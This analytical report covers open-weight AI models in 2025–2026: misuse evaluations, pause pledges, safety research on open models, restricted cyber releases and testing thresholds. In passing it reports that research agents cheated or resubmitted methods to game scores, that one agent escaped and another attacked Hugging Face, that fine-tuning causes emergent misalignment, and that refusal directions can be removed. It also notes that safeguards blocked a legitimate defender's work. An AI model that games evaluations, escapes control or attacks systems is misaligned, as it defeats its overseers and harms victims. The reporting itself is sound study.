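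These tests often come too late to affect a release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few hacking tests. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks, and Moonshot released the weights anyway. Such a report can still warn defenders, but it can't prevent a release unless the developer agrees to wait or is legally required to.

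### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous it could become. In most earlier releases, developers had tested whether the finished model refused dangerous requests, even though attackers could remove those refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

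The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on compute, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, which didn't reduce its general ability. They then trained it to search the web and solve biology problems, including laboratory instructions with errors inserted by another model. They trained a separate version on hacking challenges.

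OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision. One was whether an attacker could raise the model to OpenAI's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not, even with OpenAI's own training methods. The modified model scored lower than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which is itself below the High level, on three of the four internal biology tests and one point higher on the fourth. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

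Wallace and colleagues also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would increase the biological risk from open-weight models overall. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the modified gpt-oss. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the modified gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. They also found that removing about half of certain biology data from gpt-oss's early training had no substantial effect on its biology scores, so this cheap precaution may not achieve much.

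The second question concerns only marginal risk, so the standard loosens with every release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this a "moving target" and object that no outside body oversaw the decision. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. But rich companies have also skipped public evaluations. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), the same three researchers criticise Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

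### What a minimal evaluation needs

Most developers could not repeat OpenAI's study, but they may not need to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) divides misuse tests into automated tests, trials with human volunteers, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Automated tests need little supervision and are easy to repeat, but they are poor at imitating an attacker who keeps adjusting a plan.

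Developers rarely say how many people their evaluations take or what they cost. The methods give a rough idea:

| Part of the evaluation | What it needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions and hacking tasks | Chips to run the model, and someone able to set up the tests and check the results | Free software and public test sets, or institutes with private ones |
| A version without refusals | Basic skill in modifying models | Shared tools |
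| Worst-case training | Training specialists, expert-made data and up to millions of dollars of compute | The original developer or a public institute |
| Expert red-teaming | Biologists, chemists and security specialists (Anthropic used 11 experts for biology and chemistry) | Government laboratories and security firms |
| Trials with volunteers | Many participants, supervisors and perhaps a laboratory for several weeks | Public funders, for one or two models in each generation |

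A small developer could start with automated tests on a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues note that a model which does badly on hacking tests almost certainly lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks alone, although a good score doesn't prove that it is dangerous. Cheap tests can therefore rule out weak models, so that experts need to examine only those that do well. Ten attacks on AISI's simulated company network would cost less than $500 at the price AISI paid for GLM-5.2. Building the network and interpreting the results take much more expertise than running the attacks.

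Worst-case training is expensive, but the larger open-weight developers can afford it. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so a study costing $1 million to $10 million would have used roughly 1 to 10% of that. By July 2026, investors valued the company at about $65 billion. A firm of ten people could not run the same study.

But that firm has probably fine-tuned somebody else's model. If a worst-case study shows that even a well-funded attacker can't make the original model dangerous, most small modifications won't either. The number of expensive studies needed then depends on the number of original models, which is far smaller than the number of firms using them. This works only if developers disclose which models they started from and whose outputs they trained on, and Chae and colleagues find that they rarely do so in a standard way.

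Public institutes could supply much of the scarce expertise, along with private tests that developers can't train their models to pass. They would have to agree on methods, since even small differences can affect the results. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of attacks on Chrome in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report with AISI. But an institute can't replace someone inside the company with the authority to delay a release.

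### Weaker promises to pause

Companies with large safety teams may still not act on what those teams find. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that this voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting alternative.

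Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this promise with a policy that makes pausing depend on how far it is ahead of its competitors. This resembles the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A reasonable argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops while a careless rival is a few weeks behind, the public gains a few weeks and the careless company then takes the lead. But if every company makes its promise depend on the others, none of them has to stop first. One reviewer argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

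Developers of cheap models probably aren't the main reason it is hard for AI companies to pause. A company worries most about its nearest rival, and the lead has been moving among a few rich American companies. Competition among them would make it hard to pause even if no open-weight models existed.

Companies did pause parts of their work later in 2026, however, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI announced in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training of its most capable models again after an agent escaped in September. Anthropic said it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. But these pauses followed security failures, and two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month lead. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company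 would stop for a year because of a danger it had only predicted.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support the option of a longer, coordinated pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals require companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The companies haven't defined what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

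### A year's slowdown with followers four months behind

Suppose all the leading companies stopped advancing for 12 months so that safety research could catch up. If open-weight developers were four months behind and kept their usual pace, they would draw level after four months and have another eight to move ahead. The leaders would stay ahead only if the followers slowed down too or depended on the leaders for their progress.

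A simple formula gives the result for other cases:

leaders' remaining lead = L − T × (f − s)

L is the lag in months, and T is the length of the slowdown. The followers' speed f and the leaders' speed s are fractions of their normal speed. One month of lead means the progress that the frontier normally makes in a month. These are the results after 12 months:

| Leaders' speed | Followers' speed | With a 4-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
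|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Normal | Followers 8 months ahead | Followers 4 months ahead |
| Half | Normal | Followers 2 months ahead | Leaders 2 months ahead |
| Stopped | Half | Followers 2 months ahead | Leaders 2 months ahead |
| Stopped | Quarter | Leaders 1 month ahead | Leaders 5 months ahead |
| Half | Half | Leaders 4 months ahead | Leaders 8 months ahead |

The eight-month lag is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the leaders stop completely, followers have to slow to less than a third of their normal speed when the lag is four months, or less than two thirds when it is eight. Leaders can pause for less than the lag without followers' cooperation, but this reduces their lead.

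Followers that rely on copying might slow down without any agreement, but only as they approached the frontier. Until then, they could still learn from the leaders' existing models and close most of the gap at full speed. If they took four months to catch up and could then advance at a quarter of normal speed by themselves, they would finish the year two months ahead, not one month behind as in the table. If they couldn't advance at all by themselves, they would stop at the leaders' old level.

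Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth. If The Decoder is right that distillation explains Kimi K3's weak hacking results, followers depend heavily on what leaders let them copy. But Moonshot also designed a more efficient model of its own. Followers have less compute than leaders, so they would probably slow down once they had to discover new capabilities themselves.

If open-weight developers overtook the leaders, the most advanced models could belong to companies that publish no tests for dangerous abilities. An agreement would therefore have to include at least the few open-weight developers close enough to do so. Getting their consent would be far easier than getting the consent of everyone who uses their models, but it would require American and Chinese companies to trust each other or accept inspections.

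The leaders could instead make copying harder by keeping their best models and methods to themselves. This might slow their followers, but if the leaders kept improving those models in private, the gap in capability between a few companies and everyone else would grow. Outsiders would therefore need to check that the leaders had slowed their internal development as well as their public releases.

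## What independent researchers have done with cheap and open models

A pause in AI development does little good unless someone uses the time to make AI safer. Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models let far more people do this work, because anyone can examine and modify them. After the US government ordered a review of open models in October 2023, CSET listed this as one of the models' main potential benefits, but also noted that many people lacked the compute and data for serious research. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support both points.

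No one seems to have published figures on how much safety research uses open models. But even researchers backed by a leading company rely on them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that every project in the company's fellowship programme uses open models.

### When a paid interface is enough

Researchers without access to a closed model's weights can still ask it thousands of questions, try to get round its safeguards or run it as an agent. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers trained a copy to write insecure code, which made it misaligned in other ways, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another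 model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A developer that distils from a flawed model might therefore copy the flaw through data that look harmless, at least if both models started from the same weights.

The company that owns a closed model decides which kinds of fine-tuning to allow and doesn't let customers see inside the network. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations that produce a model's answers, therefore need the weights. Researchers who study how training data shape a model also need either the original data or enough money to train a model from scratch.

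### Tracing misalignment to stories about villains

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, matters more broadly as AI gets cheaper because a small firm could cause it by accident if it fine-tuned an open model on bad data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside four open-weight models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into "features" that often correspond to recognisable themes. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety. By adjusting single features, the researchers could make a normal model give misaligned answers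 up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open training collection for the origin of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The researchers needed access to the weights to adjust the features, and access to the training data to trace where they came from.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Such work could eventually help warn small developers of misalignment before they fine-tune a model.

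### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, but it is harder to teach the model knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University, tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They used an open Llama model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers related to dangerous biology. They then removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

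| Test | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology (guessing gives 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Completing statements on the same subjects | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. An attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

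A compute contract worth $476,000 covered the training runs, and a cloud company donated chips for developing the filters. The contract was large for a university but only about one ten-thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For a developer that is training a model anyway, the filtering itself adds less than 1% to the compute.

Filtering hardly changed gpt-oss's biology scores. This may be because OpenAI removed only about half of certain biology data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' list caught 98% of the relevant papers in a test. A larger model may also be better at inferring the missing knowledge from the remaining data. In 2025, several leading companies said they filtered their training data, but none published precise details, so outsiders couldn't use their experience to settle the question.

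### Do results from small models carry over?

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2,100 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as O'Brien and colleagues used for one of their models. A safety method that works at the smaller scale may fail at the larger one.

Emergent misalignment does seem to carry over from open-weight models to closed ones. It occurs in GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found it in reasoning models during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's researchers traced it to "misaligned persona" features, much like those that Vetter and colleagues later found in open models. They also found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

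A training method from Anthropic did not transfer to another setting. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) studied how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, as people might have to do with AI that surpasses them. The experiments used two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by adjusting existing methods. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

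The researchers then tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved the result by half a point, within the margin of error. The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between pairs of answers, and these gave too weak a signal on Anthropic's production data. Wen and colleagues tested only one method, and they suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have worked.

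One success and one failure can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. Emergent misalignment is a general tendency that researchers have observed in many models, whereas the agents tuned their method to one pair of models. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given. Small open models may therefore be better for discovering what can go wrong than for perfecting a fix.

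### Automated research with and without a score

Two studies of automated research in the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other, although both used Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that agents outperformed experienced safety researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents produced two papers that experts rejected.

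| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure, such as deception, in a small open model | Answer the main question of an unpublished research paper |
| Resources | Five agents for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt | Six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus chips for experiments |
| Judge | Automatic tests | An author of the original paper |
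| Result | Agents reduced all ten failures | 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other |

According to Anthropic, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

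The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents had about 150 scored attempts at each problem. If, for example, all methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 would still score about 8 points above average, and the best of six about 4 points above. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues detected cheating of some kind in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts.

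Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score to improve. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But they gave up on promising ideas after small, inconclusive tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on one of the questions, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

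The sample was only two papers, and the judges knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, while Anthropic sells the agents that did well in its own study. Even so, the two studies' results are compatible. Agents can make progress when they have a reliable test for picking the best of many attempts, but they are much worse at deciding what to test and when to start again.

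Much of alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a system that was still misaligned. Cheap agents could make this worse by producing papers faster than experts can check them.

### Who gains from cheap research agents

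Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent in their study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training. Anthropic has published the software that coordinates the agents, so a university group can use it on small open models. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could do months of research in hours, but only a rich organisation could pay for that many.

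A larger budget buys more attempts, but with diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 attempts is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 150,000 is about 4.5. A company that can afford a thousand times as many attempts will probably find a better method, but not one a thousand times better. Designing good tests may become the scarce skill, and outsiders can help with that without a large data centre.

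The bigger advantage for companies is access to their own models. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result covers only ten kinds of failure, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment because Anthropic doesn't release unfinished models.

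Outsiders also lack a company's training records, which might show when a bad tendency first appeared in a model. They can't always use the best released models for research either. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

Better open-weight models would solve only part of this problem. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so few university groups can afford to retrain it repeatedly. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, so even one experiment could need many long, expensive runs. Grants for compute would help with these costs, but would not give researchers access to companies' unreleased models and training records.

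### Does open access speed up capability more than safety?

Researchers can also use the same weights and agents to make AI more capable. This is a particular concern for automated research, because capability is usually easier to score than alignment. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Kirgis and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models.

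Safety findings can also help attackers directly. Researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Chen and colleagues' agents adjusted this direction to make models harder to trick, but others remove it to create "abliterated" models, which are less likely to refuse.

Whether open access helps overall depends on how much it speeds up each kind of research. Suppose that, at the present pace, safety researchers need ten more years and dangerous systems are eight years away, so safety will come two years too late. These are the results if open access speeds up research by various amounts:

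| Safety research | Capability research | How late safety comes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 5% faster | About 5 months |
| 25% faster | 25% faster | About 1 year 7 months |
| 5% faster | 25% faster | About 3 years 1 month |

Nobody has measured how much outsiders' work on small models speeds up capability research. It probably speeds up the frontier only a little, because leading companies already spend billions of dollars on such research, but it may do more for developers who are trying to catch up. The effect also depends on the project. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data does almost nothing for a model's general ability, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed. Software that automatically searches for better training methods could be just as useful to someone who only wants a higher capability score.

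Alignment research may also help people who want to concentrate power. A method that makes AI follow its developer's wishes more reliably would also help a head of state planning a coup to control an army of robots. Keeping such methods secret would limit them to the few companies and governments that already have the most capable systems, and make it harder for everyone else to prevent accidents. Publishing them at least lets outsiders look for ways to detect hidden loyalties in AI systems, which they can practise on open models.

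## Restricted releases and testing rules: effects on misuse and on market power

A company that keeps an alignment method secret denies it to attackers, but also to anyone who might check the company's work. A company faces a similar choice when its model is too good at hacking to sell to everyone. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each limited such abilities to selected defenders at first. This gave the defenders time to prepare, but it also let two companies decide who could use the best tools to protect themselves.

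### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations joined a programme to use the model for cyber defence: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

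The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have fixed both. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

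Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published figures for each stage of the work:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
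| Anthropic reported a high or critical flaw to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. At 75 patches every six weeks, they would need about six years to repair the roughly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expects to confirm from this scan. The true pace is probably faster, because many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for preparing a repair, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later began offering grants for repairs.

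Much open-source software has too few people to write and check repairs, and a model that is better at finding flaws makes their backlog longer. A head start helps defenders little if they can't act on it, and it may even do harm if somebody steals the list of unrepaired flaws.

The head start was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and did as well on AISI's simulated company network. By the end of July, anyone could download Kimi K3, which had also completed the attack once. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

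### Organisations without access

In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number is 200,000, about one in a thousand had access at that point. Choosing widely used suppliers makes this less unfair, because a repaired operating system protects everyone who installs the update. But repairs to other organisations' software don't fix flaws in booking software that a hospital wrote itself.

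European authorities were among those still waiting for access to Claude Mythos in April. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites POLITICO interviews with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's agency had confirmed talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to run tests. Britain's AISI had already tested the model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks.

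Large American banks also got access before European ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have the model, to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. A bank that finds its security flaws months before its rivals find theirs gains a commercial advantage as well as a safer system.

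On 12 June, the American government issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns*). Some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government approved. The episode helped prompt the British government to study how losing access to American models would affect the country (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

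Such a directive may keep a dangerous tool from a hostile state. But it also lets one government take a defensive tool away from its allies, which it could not do if they had downloaded the weights.

### Withholding one ability instead of a whole model

OpenAI took a narrower approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to receive OpenAI's highest danger rating for hacking, "Critical". The company planned to release the model but reserve its most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well.

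OpenAI said it would later offer advanced security work with Astra through Daybreak Blue. This is one of two levels of its programme for approved defenders, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced in August. At that time, Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer hacking filters, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that can check whether an attack on a flaw would work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from frontier models.

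Anthropic now separates abilities in a similar way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. On a test of scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so most customers lose very little outside the restricted fields.

Withholding only a model's dangerous ability concentrates power less than withholding the whole model, because businesses, journalists and opposition parties can still use the rest. But unlike keeping the whole model private, this approach relies on safeguards to stop every determined attacker who buys the public version. AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested.

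Anthropic's restricted models have also become cheaper to use, and access to them is easier to apply for. Once partners had used up their credits, Mythos Preview cost them $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, or 68% less. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three access tiers.

### When safeguards refuse the victim

In July, such filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its investigators wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant showing the model real attack commands and malicious code. Filters on commercial models blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as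 Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the hosted models were also slower and more expensive to work with, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face says this let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords and keys had to leave the company. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

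That caution is sensible because few victims have Hugging Face's chips and expertise, and CAISI's tests showed that GLM-5.2 would also help an attacker. The case is good evidence that refusals can slow a legitimate defender in an emergency, but it doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a developer who said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security flaws for $250 after American models refused. SiliconANGLE notes that this is one developer's account, not a controlled comparison.

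Sacks is right that a restriction protects little once an equally good open model exists. Most attackers can switch to the open model, while defenders who rely on the closed one still face refusals. But Mythos Preview could do things that no open model could do in April, so restricting it did delay some attackers. A restriction could come with a review date, perhaps four to eight months after release, when testers would check whether open models had caught up. Without one, a company could keep the commercial benefits of exclusive access long after the restriction had stopped protecting the public.

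### Three routes to entrenchment

Exclusive use of the strongest tools can entrench the companies that have them. Microsoft, Google and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and Glasswing let them test these products with a model that smaller competitors couldn't use. Developers have a further advantage because they don't need to ask for access. Anthropic's own flaw-scanning service, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, and Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales to cyber defenders a critical source of revenue. Both developers therefore compete with some of the firms whose applications for access they judge. There is no public evidence that either has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but outsiders would find this hard to detect. Forethought warns of a wider danger, that exclusive access could help a small group seize power.

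Compliance costs also favour large developers, though less visibly. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whoever built it. If the law requires $5 million of tests, that is 0.5% of the budget of a $1 billion programme but 50% of the budget of a $10 million one. The smaller developer may have to give up building its own model and either rent one from a large competitor or sell itself to one. Slow tests can have a similar effect. A company with a dozen products can wait three months for permission to release one of them, but a start-up with one product may run out of money.

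The third source of entrenchment is control over who counts as a trusted user. OpenAI considers factors including the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor probably favours a large security company over an unknown researcher with no employer, even if the researcher is better at finding flaws. OpenAI also forbids organisations with Trusted Access for Cyber from extending that access to outside customers or building it into products for them. This stops criminals from buying access second-hand, but it also prevents a start-up from using these abilities in a service that might compete with OpenAI's.

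Some alternatives are less restrictive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build the model into tools that security teams already use, so a hospital could benefit without needing its own approval. Anthropic would still choose which toolmakers to work with.

Monitoring gives the developer further power over its customers. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to check for misuse, and this data could reveal which customers have unrepaired flaws. The company has announced a system that would store the data on customers' computers instead. In the meantime, some customers who were already exempt from retention can remain so. This intrudes on privacy far less than the universal surveillance Bostrom describes, but it follows the same reasoning that whoever must rule out misuse needs to see what people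 are doing.

### Exempting small developers

Exempting small firms from testing rules can keep compliance costs from reducing competition. This works well as long as only rich firms can build dangerous models, but decoupling undermines that assumption. If a small developer can match last year's frontier models, the exemption covers some of the models that most need testing.

California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Z.ai, with revenue of $105 million in 2025, would fall below the revenue threshold. Yet by July 2026 investors valued it at about 600 times its 2025 revenue, and its GLM-5.2 model was only months behind the frontier in hacking. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to what a firm can build or afford.

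Compute thresholds can treat similarly capable models differently. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 is above this line and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although the two are almost equally capable on its index. The EU can also designate individual models below the line, but this helps only if officials learn how capable those models are. By the same estimates, neither model would reach California's compute threshold.

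Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year to cover the same ability. After a little over three years, it would reach the amount of compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their research models, and a rule for a handful of companies would then apply to university experiments.

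A threshold based on spending has the same problem. A capability that costs $500 million to train today would cost $10 million in 3.6 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, in 2.2 years if it rose sixfold, and in under a year if it rose sixtyfold. Any fixed exemption for small budgets will eventually cover models as capable as today's frontier. Regulators must then either accept more misuse and accidents or remove the exemption and push small developers out of the market.

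### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's launch in July turned this dilemma into a public argument. According to Anthropic, reports suggested that some American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a coalition of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic didn't sign.

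The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet. They argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If the whole economy relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and competition suffers. Open models let many people study how a model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

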